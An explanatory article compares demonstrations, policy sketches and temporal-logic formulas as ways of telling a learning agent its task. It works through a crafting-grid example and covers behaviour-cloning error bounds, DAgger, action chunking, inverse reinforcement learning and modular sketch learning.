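# Demonstrations, policy sketches and formal specifications: three ways to tell a learning agent what to do

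## What are the three ways of telling a learning agent what to do?

A learning agent is a program or robot that improves its behaviour from data or practice. People don't write out its every move in advance, but they still have to tell it what the task is. They can perform the task and record themselves (a demonstration), list the steps by name without explaining what the names mean (a policy sketch), or write down which outcomes count as success in a language with exact rules (a formal specification). Each method leaves the agent with something different to work out, and a small computer game is enough to illustrate the differences.

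### The crafting world

Andreas, Klein and Levine built a flat grid world inspired by the game Minecraft for *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (2017). In it, an agent gathers raw materials and turns them into objects at crafting stations. One of the ten crafting tasks is to make a stick by getting wood and then using a workbench. In this world, the agent needs a bridge to cross water. Suppose instead that it can walk into the water, but its owner forbids this. The task is now to get wood, then use the workbench, and never enter the water.

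In this example, the map is four columns wide and three rows high. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, at column 1, row 1, written (1,1). There is wood at (1,3), a workbench at (4,1) and water at (2,2). The agent has five actions: a step up, down, left or right, and USE, which works on whatever object is directly in front of it.

A *state* is everything about the world at one moment that matters for what happens next: where the agent is, which way it faces, what it carries and what the map contains. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action based on what it observes. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

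In *reinforcement learning* nobody tells the agent which action is right. It tries things, receives a number after each action, and adjusts its policy so that the numbers add up to more. The rule that produces the numbers is the *reward function*. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, write the quantity to maximise as the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t$$

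where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the length of the run, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Andreas and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.9. At that setting a reward of 1 is worth about 0.35 if it arrives after ten steps and about 0.12 after twenty, so a quick stick beats a slow one.

An obvious reward function for the example gives a reward of 1 when the agent uses the workbench while carrying wood and 0 at every other step, and ends the run with no reward if the agent enters the water. It is correct and takes a minute to write, but every run earns 0 until the agent makes its first stick, so the agent can't tell better runs from worse ones. The quickest safe way to make a stick on this map takes six actions, and only one sequence of six works. An agent that picks among its five actions at random has a 1 in $5^6$ = 15,625 chance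 of choosing that sequence. Allowing longer runs gives it more ways to succeed, but bigger maps and longer recipes lower the odds again.

*Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) isolates the effect with a chain of states. Each state offers two actions, and the agent gets a reward only if it chooses correctly at every state. Random play finds that reward about once in $2^N$ runs for a chain of $N$ states, or roughly once in a thousand runs for ten states, a million for twenty, and $10^{30}$ for a hundred, the longest chain in the experiment. An agent that took a random action 5% of the time and its best-looking action otherwise learned nothing, even on the shortest chain. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) make the general point in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* that learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states under this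 kind of random exploration.

Cleverer exploration helps. Osband and colleagues propose one such method, and agents that tracked their own uncertainty learned on the shorter chains, though they also struggled at a hundred states. In the crafting world, Andreas and colleagues report that on tasks of four or five named steps, an agent that starts by acting at random "essentially never discovers the reward signal". Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, later ran the same ten tasks and called plain Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, "hopeless" there.

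Even after finding the reward once, the agent has to work out which of its earlier actions contributed to it, a difficulty that Gammelli and colleagues list among the basic problems of the field. The reward arrives with the last USE, but the first step towards the wood was just as necessary. A person who supplies more than a number at the end can shorten both the search for the reward and the search for the actions that led to it.

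### One task, written three times

For a **demonstration**, someone plays the game while the computer records each state and the action that followed. Leaving out the direction the agent faces, the record looks like this:

| Step | Position | Carrying | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,1) | nothing | up |
| 2 | (1,2) | nothing | USE |
| 3 | (1,2) | wood | down |
| 4 | (1,1) | wood | right |
| 5 | (2,1) | wood | right |
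| 6 | (3,1) | wood | USE |

The agent stands on the same square at steps 1 and 4 but takes a different action at each, because by step 4 it has the wood. A policy that depended only on position could not reproduce the run.

The record contains no reward. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) likewise describes demonstration data in general as pairs of states and actions without the reward. According to Gammelli and colleagues, the learner can do without one because imitation learning assumes that the expert's behaviour is already good, or at least good enough to copy. The learner can either predict the expert's action in each state (behaviour cloning) or infer a reward function that would explain those actions and then optimise it (inverse reinforcement learning).

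The only evidence in the recording of the rule about water is that the player never enters it. After picking up the wood, the player went down and then right. Going right and then down would have been just as quick but would have led through the water. From one recording, we can't tell whether the player was avoiding water or just happened to go the other way.

The **policy sketch** is much shorter: *get wood, use workbench*.

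Andreas and colleagues describe sketches as "short, ungrounded, symbolic representations" of a task. *Grounding* a symbol means connecting it to states or actions in the agent's world, which a sketch does not do. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a boss who tells you to get the "dax" and then throw away the "blick". You would know the order of the two steps but not what to pick up. An agent that receives "get wood" is in the same position, and replacing "get wood" with "dax" in every sketch would not change its training.

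Sketches show which steps tasks have in common. "Get wood" occurs in eight of the ten crafting sketches, so the agent can learn one piece of behaviour for it, a *subpolicy*, and reuse it for planks, beds and axes. But a sketch does not define the task. The names in it don't determine whether a run succeeded, and it can't include "never enter the water", because that isn't a step. Success therefore has to be marked in some other way. Andreas and colleagues used a reward at the end of the task. *TACO* (Shiarlis, Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2018) used demonstrations instead, in the same crafting world among others, and its learner had to work out which part of each recording matched which name.

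A **formal specification** of the same task is *eventually wood, and after that eventually the workbench, and never water*. In temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, this is written ◇(wood ∧ ◇workbench) ∧ □¬water, where ◇ means "eventually" and □ means "always".

The three words in it are *propositions*, facts that are either true or false at each moment. Once their values are known at every step, the sentence classifies every possible trajectory as a success or a failure. The recorded run succeeds because "wood" becomes true after the second action, "workbench" becomes true after the sixth, and "water" never does. A run that uses the workbench, then fetches the wood and stops, fails. A run that passes through (2,2) also fails, even if it then makes a good stick. The language has exact semantics, which means that the sentence gives a definite result for every run, including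 those nobody imagined when writing it.

*Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Formulas and Reward Machines* (2021) writes the crafting task "make plank" in this form, as one "eventually" followed by another. Toro Icarte and colleagues encoded all ten sketched tasks as reward machines, small automata that track events in the game and give rewards based on them.

The success test depends on a *labelling function*, which takes a state and returns the propositions that are true in it. In a game, this function takes almost no work to build. *LTL-Transfer* (2022), which also uses a Minecraft-like grid, makes a proposition true when the agent enters a cell that holds the corresponding object. A robot with a camera has to tell water from wet floor, which is a separate perception problem that the formula doesn't help solve. According to Li and colleagues, nearly all deep reinforcement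 learning with formal languages has relied on detectors that researchers built by hand from the simulator. Their own system learns the detectors instead, but it needs trajectories labelled for each proposition. With either kind of detector, if the detector misses a puddle, a run through the puddle satisfies the specification.

| | The person supplies | The learner must still have |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Recorded runs of states and actions | A way to act in states that no recording covers; it needs no reward function |
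| Policy sketch | An ordered list of subtask names | A reward or a set of demonstrations, because the names define nothing |
| Formal specification | A test that every trajectory passes or fails | Detectors for the propositions, and a way to find behaviour that passes |

Demonstrations, formulas and sketches differ in whether and when they need grounding, which means connecting symbols to what they refer to in the agent's environment. A demonstration has no symbols to ground, at least when the person operates the agent's own controls, because it already consists of the agent's states and actions. Someone has to ground a formula's symbols before anyone can apply it. The names in a sketch get their meaning during training, so the person who wrote "get wood" has to check afterwards whether the agent learned the meaning they intended.

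### Cutting up the space of behaviours

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, divides the subject slightly differently. In a seminar talk at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, he described four ways of getting machines to do what people want. In direct programming, a person writes the rules of behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the person writes a reward function and the machine looks for behaviour that scores well. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine infers the reward function by watching a person. The fourth way is for a person to give rewards directly, one at a time, while the machine learns, which is slow but spares them from writing a reward function.

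A seminar participant suggested picturing a space in which each point is one complete way for the machine to behave. Programmed rules remove regions of this space. A reward function gives every point a number. Demonstrations mark a few points as examples of what the person wants. Direct rewards score points as the machine visits them.

In the stick task, the temporal-logic sentence separates acceptable runs from unacceptable ones. The recorded run is a single example of an acceptable run, and the learner has to guess which others are acceptable. The sketch requires behaviour in two consecutive parts, but almost any behaviour can be split in two, so a sketch on its own rules out almost nothing. It starts to constrain the agent when other tasks use the same names, because the same piece of behaviour then has to work in all of them.

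Rules are appealing when, as in the water example, the requirement fits in one sentence. A car could learn to stop at red lights from penalties for crashing, or from many recordings of drivers who stop, but stating the rule is more direct.

"Direct specification" means writing down the requirement itself, whether as a program, a hand-written reward function or a logical formula. These differ in what they fix. The program "up, USE, down, right, right, USE" fixes the exact actions, so it fails as soon as somebody moves the workbench. A reward function leaves the actions open and scores the results. As Toro Icarte and colleagues point out, artificial agents don't perceive reward by nature, so someone has to program it. That person doesn't always have to be an engineer. In *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Ayalew, Wang and colleagues, including Littman,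 designed and tested two ways for non-technical users to specify such problems for robots.

A score does not by itself define success. Suppose the reward function gives 1 for each piece of wood and 5 for a stick. On a map with plenty of wood, and ignoring the discount, an agent that gathers six pieces without making a stick gets the same total reward as one that gathers a single piece and makes the stick. The totals can't be used to tell which run failed. A temporal-logic formula that requires a stick classifies the first run as a failure, while leaving the agent free to choose its route. This makes temporal logic the clearest case of direct specification to compare with demonstrations and sketches.

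People usually combine these methods when they instruct each other. In the AIhub interview *Code to Joy* (2023), Littman recalled reading the manual of a faulty dishwasher and noticing that it kept pairing a rule for what goes in the top rack with a list of items that fit the rule. Computers, Littman complained, get either "all rules, no examples" or "all examples, no rules". Littman thinks people use both because each makes up for the other's weaknesses, which gives the best chance of being understood. In 2023, Littman considered the problem of doing the same for machines still unsolved.

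## How does an agent learn from demonstrations, and where does copying fail?

### Predicting the demonstrator's next action

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to use demonstrations. Each of the six rows in the stick recording becomes one training example, with the state as the input and the player's action as the right answer. A hundred recordings of that length give six hundred examples, and training then works as it does for any other prediction problem, such as labelling photographs.

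The policy is usually a neural network that takes in a state and assigns a probability to each of the five actions. Training adjusts the network to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the recordings. One possible loss counts the rows where the network's favourite action differs from the player's. The more common choice, which developers also use to train language models to predict the next word, is log loss:

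$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of recordings, $T$ is the number of steps in each, and $\pi(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action $a_t^i$ in the recorded state $s_t^i$.

Log loss depends on how confident the network is. Suppose one network gives the player's action a probability of 0.51 in all six rows, and another gives it 0.99. Neither makes a mistake by the simple count, but their log losses are about 4.04 and 0.06. If the agent draws its actions from these probabilities, it reproduces the whole run 1.8% of the time with the first network and 94% of the time with the second. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so a low log loss means a high chance of reproducing entire recordings, which will matter for long tasks.

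Once trained, the agent reads the current state, picks an action from the network's output, and repeats. For a robot, the state is usually a camera image and the action is a list of numbers that specify, for example, where the gripper should move next. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that a robot with low error on the demonstrations can still fail when it runs if they don't cover the states it meets.

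The crafting game has the same problem. Suppose the agent has its wood, reaches (3,1) next to the workbench, and presses "up" instead of USE. It now stands at (3,2), where the player never went. None of the six rows contains the right action for that square, so the network's output there is a guess.

### How small mistakes add up

An agent's mistake changes what it sees next, unlike an image classifier's mistake, which doesn't affect the photographs that follow. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this leads to compounding errors, with a bound on the lost performance that grows with the square of the task's length.

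Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that the learner picks a wrong action at any one step, measured on the states that the expert visits. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost of a run. Then

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy and $\hat\pi$ is the learned one. One factor of $T$ is there because the learner has $T$ chances to make its first mistake. The other is there because, after that mistake, it may be in unfamiliar states for the rest of the run and get every remaining step wrong.

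With 100 steps and an error of 0.001 a step, the bound is $100^2\times 0.001=10$. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time can therefore incur up to a tenth of the greatest possible cost. The bound isn't very pessimistic. About 9.5% of runs contain at least one slip, and if every step after the first slip goes wrong, the average cost is about 4.9, roughly half the bound.

The obvious remedy is to show the learner how to get back on track. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

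1. Train a policy on the expert's own runs.
2. Let that policy act, and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on everything, and go back to step 2.

In the crafting game, the player would look at the agent standing on (3,2) and supply the right action for that square.

Suppose the learner now has an error of $\epsilon$ on the states that it visits itself. Suppose also that a single wrong action costs at most $u$ if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The extra cost is then at most $uT\epsilon$. With $u=1$, the same 100 steps and the same error give 0.1 instead of 10. (The full guarantee for DAgger adds a constant that doesn't grow with $T$, so the comparison holds only up to constants.)

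The improvement depends on $u$. A player who takes a wrong step onto a dry square loses a step or two, because they can walk back, but a player who steps into the water loses the whole run. Knowing what the expert would have done next doesn't help then. If one mistake can lose all $T$ steps, then $u=T$ and the bound is quadratic again.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so a bad turn sends the kart over the edge. A person supplied the steering, and each round of training used one lap, or about 1,000 examples. The policy cloned from the person's laps didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart stopped falling off. In a Super Mario game, the cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before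 reaching one, so the data had no examples of getting unstuck.

DAgger's drawback is that the expert has to stay available during training to give the correct actions for states the learner reaches. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes it as supervised learning with interaction added, and that interaction can be expensive or impossible to arrange.

### When long tasks carry no penalty

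Both bounds take the error per step as given. But a recording that is twice as long contains twice as many examples, so the learner might make fewer mistakes per step on longer tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that a learner can rely on this if it minimises log loss, but not if it merely counts mismatches.

Their argument looks at whole runs. Start the expert and the learner in the same state. Until they first choose different actions, they pass through the same states, so the chance that they disagree somewhere in the run is the same whichever of them is in control. The older argument lost a factor of $T$ in moving from the expert's states to the learner's, and this one loses nothing. Log loss controls the chance of a disagreement anywhere in the run, and a disagreement can cost at most the total reward available. With probability at least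 $1-\delta$,

$$\text{expected reward lost}\le\frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the most reward that a run can earn, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task does not appear. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta=0.05$, the loss is at most about 8.5% of $R$, whether a run takes a hundred steps or ten thousand.

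The result has conditions:

- The expert's policy must be among the candidates.
- The policy must use the same parameters at every step. If it has separate parameters for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$ and the penalty returns.
- The total reward must stay bounded as tasks get longer. If every step can earn up to 1, then $R=T$ and the loss grows in proportion to $T$.
- The expert must be deterministic, always doing the same thing in the same state. For an expert who varies, the error generally shrinks with $\sqrt n$ instead of $n$.

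Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues also proved that questioning the expert during training, as DAgger does, gives no improvement in general. They name exceptions, such as policies with separate parameters for each step, and warn that the result does not cover practical problems, including an expert whom no candidate policy can match. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make cloning worse.

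### When they carry an exponential one

Their argument relies on the learner matching the expert exactly most of the time. That is feasible with five buttons, but a steering angle is a real number, and a learner that predicts 12.31 degrees where the expert steered 12.30 does not match. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a case where a learner gets within a distance of $1/n$ of the right function and still never matches it exactly. The error therefore has to be measured as a distance, and its effect depends on whether the physical system shrinks or magnifies it.

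Researchers have constructed tasks in which the error during a run exceeds the training error by a factor that grows like $1.05^T$, up to a ceiling, where $T$ is the number of steps. After 100 steps that factor is about 131, enough to turn a one-millimetre error into 13 centimetres. After 200 steps it exceeds 17,000. The error grows this way even though the systems in these tasks damp out disturbances, both when left alone and when the expert controls them.

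The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own expert. The learner can't tell from the recordings which world it is in, and a policy that copies the expert of one world makes the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would imitate neither expert well. A learner that knew how the system responds to its actions could avoid this problem by considering only policies that keep the system stable.

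For stable systems, the result applies to policies that are smooth, react only to the current state, and add either no random noise or the same random noise everywhere. It holds for any learning procedure that produces such a policy, including inverse reinforcement learning without further practice. For unstable systems, Simchowitz and colleagues proved a stronger version that covers every policy and every method that learns only from the expert's recordings. They also found that plain cloning works when the recordings are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path.

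This doesn't contradict the result of Foster and colleagues, even though their walking robot also had continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that bad tasks exist, and the walking robot need not be one of them. Dividing a steering angle into bins and applying the log-loss theorem doesn't always work, because the rounding error may itself grow exponentially. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) shows that the effect of rounding grows only polynomially with the length of the task if the system is stable and the binned policy gives nearly the same action probabilities in nearby states.

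### What chunks and deliberate noise repair

Robot engineers were already using a partial fix, *action chunking*, before there was a theory to explain it. The policy takes one observation, predicts a sequence of actions, and executes several of them before taking another. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that long enough chunks remove the exponential growth in errors when the system is stable by itself. Between observations, the policy can't react to its own small errors and make them worse, and the system has time to damp them out. The chunks can be fairly short, but the robot has to execute them; in the theory, predicting ten actions and executing only one doesn't help.

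Many robot arms meet the stability condition because the policy only chooses where the hand should go, and a fast low-level controller moves it there. HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal, has no such controller, and its performance got worse when Zhang and colleagues tried simple chunking on it.

For unstable systems, one remedy is to change how the demonstrations are collected. The machine adds a random disturbance to each of the expert's actions before carrying it out, but the recording keeps the action the expert intended. The learner therefore sees the expert constantly correcting small deviations. Mixing these recordings with undisturbed ones stops the learner's errors from growing exponentially, provided the system responds smoothly and the expert can stabilise it. In the HalfCheetah experiments, this method performed about as well as DAgger, without needing to run the learner during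 data collection. Recording the disturbed actions as if the expert had chosen them was catastrophic when the disturbances were large.

The results are easier to reconcile side by side, because each starts from different assumptions:

| Setting | What happens as the task gets longer |
|---|---|
| Fixed error per step on the expert's states (Ross and Bagnell) | Extra cost of up to $T^2\epsilon$ |
| Fixed error per step on the learner's own states (Ross and colleagues) | Extra cost of up to $uT\epsilon$, plus a constant for DAgger |
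| Log loss, exact matching possible, bounded total reward (Foster and colleagues) | The bound does not grow |
| Continuous actions, stable system, smooth policy that reacts only to the current state (Simchowitz and colleagues) | Error can grow exponentially |
| Continuous actions, stable system, long enough chunks (Zhang and colleagues) | Error stays within a constant multiple of the training error |
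| Continuous actions, unstable system, expert's recordings only (Simchowitz and colleagues) | Error can grow exponentially for any learner |
| Continuous actions, smooth unstable system, added disturbances (Zhang and colleagues) | Error stays within a multiple of the training error that grows in proportion to $T$ |

It is less clear that stability explains why chunking works so well in practice. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) suggest that chunking helps because people pause during demonstrations. In one simulated task, the demonstrators reach a drawer handle and wait for several steps before pulling. The image barely changes during the pause, so a policy that sees only the current image can't tell whether it should still be waiting. A chunk can include the whole pause. On one family of tasks,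 Lazzati and colleagues matched or beat chunking with a policy that chose one action at a time from an old observation. They proved that using old observations also limits compounding error. On another family of tasks, this policy didn't match chunking.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of memory more directly by changing the demonstrator and keeping the training fixed. When the demonstrator reacted only to the current state, the learned policies generally did best if they took a new observation after every action. Giving the policy a long enough observation history also removed the advantage of executing long chunks of actions. Reducing compounding error had a much smaller effect in the furniture-assembly task.

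Pauses can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues saw large gains from chunking with a computer-controlled expert that had no memory. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the small training set, or discarding the expert's many failed runs, distorted that result. The stability theorem is sound under its assumptions, but researchers still dispute how much of chunking's success it explains.

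### Inferring the reward behind the behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, the alternative to cloning, is attractive because the reward it learns can apply in situations where copied actions don't work. If somebody moves the workbench, going right at (1,1) with wood may be the wrong action, but the agent should still be rewarded for getting a stick.

A common version, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that the demonstrator prefers runs with more reward but doesn't always choose the best one. In a world without chance events, the probability of a run $\tau$ is

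$$P(\tau\mid R)=\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'}e^{R(\tau')}}$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of the run and the sum covers every possible run. Each extra unit of reward makes a run about 2.7 times as likely. The name comes from the fact that, among all distributions with the same average reward, this one has the highest entropy, meaning that it assumes as little as possible beyond that average.

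The learner looks for the reward function that makes the recordings most probable. The reward is usually a weighted sum of countable things, such as sticks made and steps spent in water. If the player makes more sticks than the current weights predict, the learner raises the weight on sticks, and it keeps adjusting the weights until the predicted and recorded counts match. Each prediction requires solving a reinforcement-learning problem to work out how an agent would behave under the current reward, although starting practice from states that the expert visited can shorten the search.

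Inferring a reward from behaviour is difficult because many rewards fit the same behaviour. If the reward only has to make the player's run optimal, then a reward of zero everywhere is enough, because every run earns 0 and none beats the player's. This reward fits the stick recording, but it would fit a recording of the player walking in circles equally well.

The maximum-entropy formula rules out this particular answer. Under zero reward, all 15,625 sequences of six actions are equally likely, so the recording has a probability of 0.00006. Two of the sequences make a stick, one by the dry route and one through the water. If a stick is worth 10 and nothing else matters, the recording's probability rises to 0.37. If going through the water cancels that reward, the probability rises to 0.59.

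So the recording favours a rule against water, but only by a factor of 1.6. Raising the value of the stick can't push that factor above 2, because a player who didn't care about water would still take the dry route half the time. This is one reason prohibitions are hard to demonstrate. The formula doesn't determine the stick's value either. Any increase makes the recording a little more probable, so the best-fitting value is infinite.

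A **prior** helps with both problems. It is a judgement, made before seeing any data, about which rewards are plausible. It can rule out absurdly large values, and it lets evidence build up. Suppose the learner starts by assigning a 10% probability to the player minding water, and each recording in which the player stays dry doubles the odds. That probability rises to 18% after one recording, 64% after four and 99% after ten. These numbers depend on the starting 10%, which somebody had to choose.

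**Varied environments** make each recording more informative. Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the player's reward, and on a new map the dry route is two steps longer than the wet one. A player who doesn't mind water would take the dry route only about 12% of the time, so one dry run now multiplies the odds that the player minds water by about 8. Longer detours would show how strongly the player minds. This assumes that the formula describes the player correctly, but someone who knows they are teaching may behave differently from someone who is just playing.

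The learner can also query the player further, by showing both routes and asking which is better, or by requesting a demonstration on a map where the remaining candidate rewards predict different behaviour. A single honest answer could settle the water question, but it would take more of the person's time. Some ambiguity will always remain, but much of it is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which run is best.

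### Robot policies in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent progress in robotics has come from cloning. According to Lazzati and colleagues, nearly every large effort to train robot policies since 2023 has used action chunks. *Physical AI* also reports that policies trained on human demonstrations have solved tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods in the same comparison failed to solve.

Policies now score close to the maximum on some standard tests. In *Temporal Policy*, Miller and Jagersand (2026) trained three kinds of policy on simulated tasks, and all three picked up an object in every trial when they had learned from skilled demonstrators. Lazzati and colleagues tested policies on a broader set of 90 simulated household tasks, with 50 successful human demonstrations for each. Policies that predicted one action from the current image succeeded 68.9% of the time. Chunking raised this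 to 89.2%, and acting on old observations raised it to 94.0%.

Harder tasks are far from solved, even in simulation. When one robot arm had to hand an object to another, chunking raised the success rate from 3.3% to only 12.6%.

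## How does an agent learn from a policy sketch?

A policy sketch names the stages of a task without giving the actions, unlike a demonstration, which contains every action but doesn't mark where each stage ends. Andreas and colleagues, who introduced policy sketches, wanted to know whether naming the stages is enough to help an agent learn.

### One subpolicy for each name

The ten crafting sketches use eight different names, and the subpolicy for each name is a small neural network. Each network receives the current state, but not the agent's task or the next name in the sketch.

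A subpolicy can also choose an extra action called STOP, which leaves the world as it is and passes control to the next name in the sketch. If $b_i$ is the name in control and $s$ is the state, then

$$(s,b_i)\to(s',b_i)\ \text{ with probability }\ \sum_a \pi_{b_i}(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

$$(s,b_i)\to(s,b_{i+1})\ \text{ with probability }\ \pi_{b_i}(\text{STOP}\mid s)$$

where $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ leads to state $s'$. In the first case the agent does something and the same subpolicy stays in charge. In the second, nothing in the world changes except who chooses the next action.

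The agent has to learn when to stop in the same way that it learns everything else, from the final reward.

### How "get wood" gets its meaning

Suppose the agent practises only making the stick, and its best run is up, USE, down, right, right, USE. Control could pass from "get wood" to "use workbench" after any number of those actions, from none to all six. All seven versions make the same stick and earn the same reward, including the one in which "get wood" performs every action.

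A second task, making planks, has the sketch *get wood, use toolshed*, with a toolshed at (3,3). Picking up the wood frees its square, so the quickest run is up, USE, up, right, USE. The first two actions are the same in both tasks and leave the agent in the same state, on (1,2) with the wood. It should then go down for a stick but up for a plank. "Get wood" can't do both, because its input doesn't include the task. If it stays in control any longer, the agent will waste steps in at least one task. The agent gets the most reward if "get wood" stops after those two actions and the workbench or toolshed subpolicy chooses the next move.

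Sharing subpolicies does less to prevent "get wood" from stopping too early. It could stop immediately if the two station subpolicies each learned to fetch wood whenever the agent was empty-handed. Other sketches partly prevent this. The sketch for rope, for instance, is *get grass, use toolshed*. If "get grass" also stopped immediately, the agent would start "use toolshed" empty-handed in both the plank and rope tasks, with nothing to indicate which material to fetch. At least one of "get wood" and "get grass" therefore has to fetch its material. Beyond that, "get wood" probably learns to fetch wood because it can do so faster, since it learns from eight tasks at once while each station subpolicy would have to learn separately.

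### The update rule and the critics

The agent collects a batch of 2,000 steps and then changes the parameters $\theta_b$ of each subpolicy:

$$\theta_b\leftarrow\theta_b+\frac{\alpha}{D}\sum_i\nabla\log\pi_b(a_i\mid s_i)\,\bigl(q_i-c_\tau(s_i)\bigr)$$

The sum runs over all steps where $b$ was in control, across all tasks. $D$ is the size of the batch, $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and $\nabla\log\pi_b(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. $q_i$ is the discounted reward that followed the action, and $c_\tau(s_i)$ is the output of a *critic*, a function that predicts this reward for task $\tau$. An action becomes more likely if the reward that followed it was higher than predicted, and less likely if it was lower.

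In the stick run, the agent picks up the wood with its second action and earns its reward with its sixth. Ignoring the STOP in between, $q$ for the second action is $0.9^4$, or about 0.66. If the critic predicted 0.2, the action gets a weight of 0.66 − 0.2 = 0.46. The same action in the plank run has a $q$ of about 0.73. Both tasks therefore push "get wood" towards pressing USE in front of wood, but they push it in opposite directions on the next step.

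Each task has its own critic because the same subpolicy, in the same state, can lead to very different rewards. Suppose the agent makes sticks reliably but has never obtained a gem, a five-step task that also begins with "get wood". At the start of a run, the correct prediction is 0.59 for the stick and 0 for the gem, but a shared critic would learn to predict about 0.3 for both. Updates would then reinforce everything "get wood" did in a stick run, including wasted moves, and discourage everything it did in a gem run, even if it took the best route to the wood. These errors cancel out on average, but they make each update much noisier.

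Andreas and colleagues tested how much the critics matter by replacing their predictions with a single constant. After 3 million runs, the agent reached less than half the performance of the full method. Letting the prediction depend on either the state or the task recovered part of the difference, and letting it depend on both worked best.

### From short sketches to long ones

Because an untrained agent would almost never complete a long task, training begins with the four two-step tasks: planks, sticks, cloth and rope. Once the average reward on each passes 0.8 out of 1, the agent also gets the three-step task, then the four-step ones, and finally the gem. By then it has practised getting wood and iron and using the workbench and toolshed, so the only new step is "use axe".

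Of the tasks currently available, the agent practises most on those it does worst at. The chance of picking a task is proportional to 1 minus its average reward, so a task with an average reward of 0.9 gets a quarter as much practice as one at 0.6. The length limit and this weighting each made learning faster, and using both worked best.

### What the experiments found

Besides the crafting world, Andreas and colleagues used a maze and a cliff. In the maze, an agent picks up keys and opens doors to reach a particular room, and the sketch lists the directions to take from room to room. In the cliff environment, a simulated four-legged robot walks along a narrow, winding path without falling off. Its sketches also consist of directions, but the robot controls its individual joints, so it has to learn to walk before it can follow a direction such as "north". Unlike the crafting agent, it gets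 small rewards for progress.

The sketch learner earned more on average than every baseline in all three environments. For crafting, the paper also gives the share of tasks completed after training:

| Learner | All ten tasks | Two new tasks, sketches given | Two new tasks, no sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared subpolicies | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| One network with the sketch as an input | 0.49 | 0.01 | not applicable |
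| A separate network for each task | 0.44 | not applicable | 0.01 |
| Option-critic, which invents its own subpolicies | 0.47 | not applicable | 0.42 |

The single network was given the same sketches as the shared subpolicies but did little better than learners given none. To benefit much from a sketch, then, an agent has to be built out of parts that correspond to the names in it. The single network also failed almost completely on new sketches, because it had overfitted to the ones it trained on.

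The new tasks were making a bed and making an axe, each with four steps. For the middle column, the agent ran the subpolicies in the order of the new sketch without any further training. The axe is an easier test than it sounds because its sketch is identical to the first four steps of the gem sketch, which stayed in the training set. The bed is a fairer test because it requires using the workbench after getting grass, and in training the step after getting grass was always using the factory or the toolshed. The published figure of 0.77 averages the two tasks, so it doesn't show how well the agent did on the bed alone.

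For the last column, the agent had no sketch. It kept its trained subpolicies and learned by trial and error which to run next. The eight subpolicy names form $8^4$ = 4,096 possible sequences of four, compared with about $10^{14}$ possible sequences of twenty single actions, so the agent is far more likely to find the reward by chance.

### What a sketch leaves open

If two names always occur together and in the same order during training, the agent can't learn from the reward where the first subtask should end and the second begin, because the reward is the same wherever the switch happens. This does no harm until someone writes a new sketch that separates the names. If "use workbench" followed "get wood" in every training task, the policy for "get wood" might have learned to walk to the workbench and use up the wood there. The sketch *get wood, use toolshed* would then fail for no visible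 reason.

A sketch fixes the number of subtasks, though not their lengths. Methods that look for subtasks without a sketch have a harder problem because they must also decide how many there are. *Identifying Selections for Unsupervised Subtask Discovery* (2024) describes a pattern that recurs unchanged throughout the data but that the learner could also cut into several smaller ones, and discourages this with a penalty on using too many subtasks.

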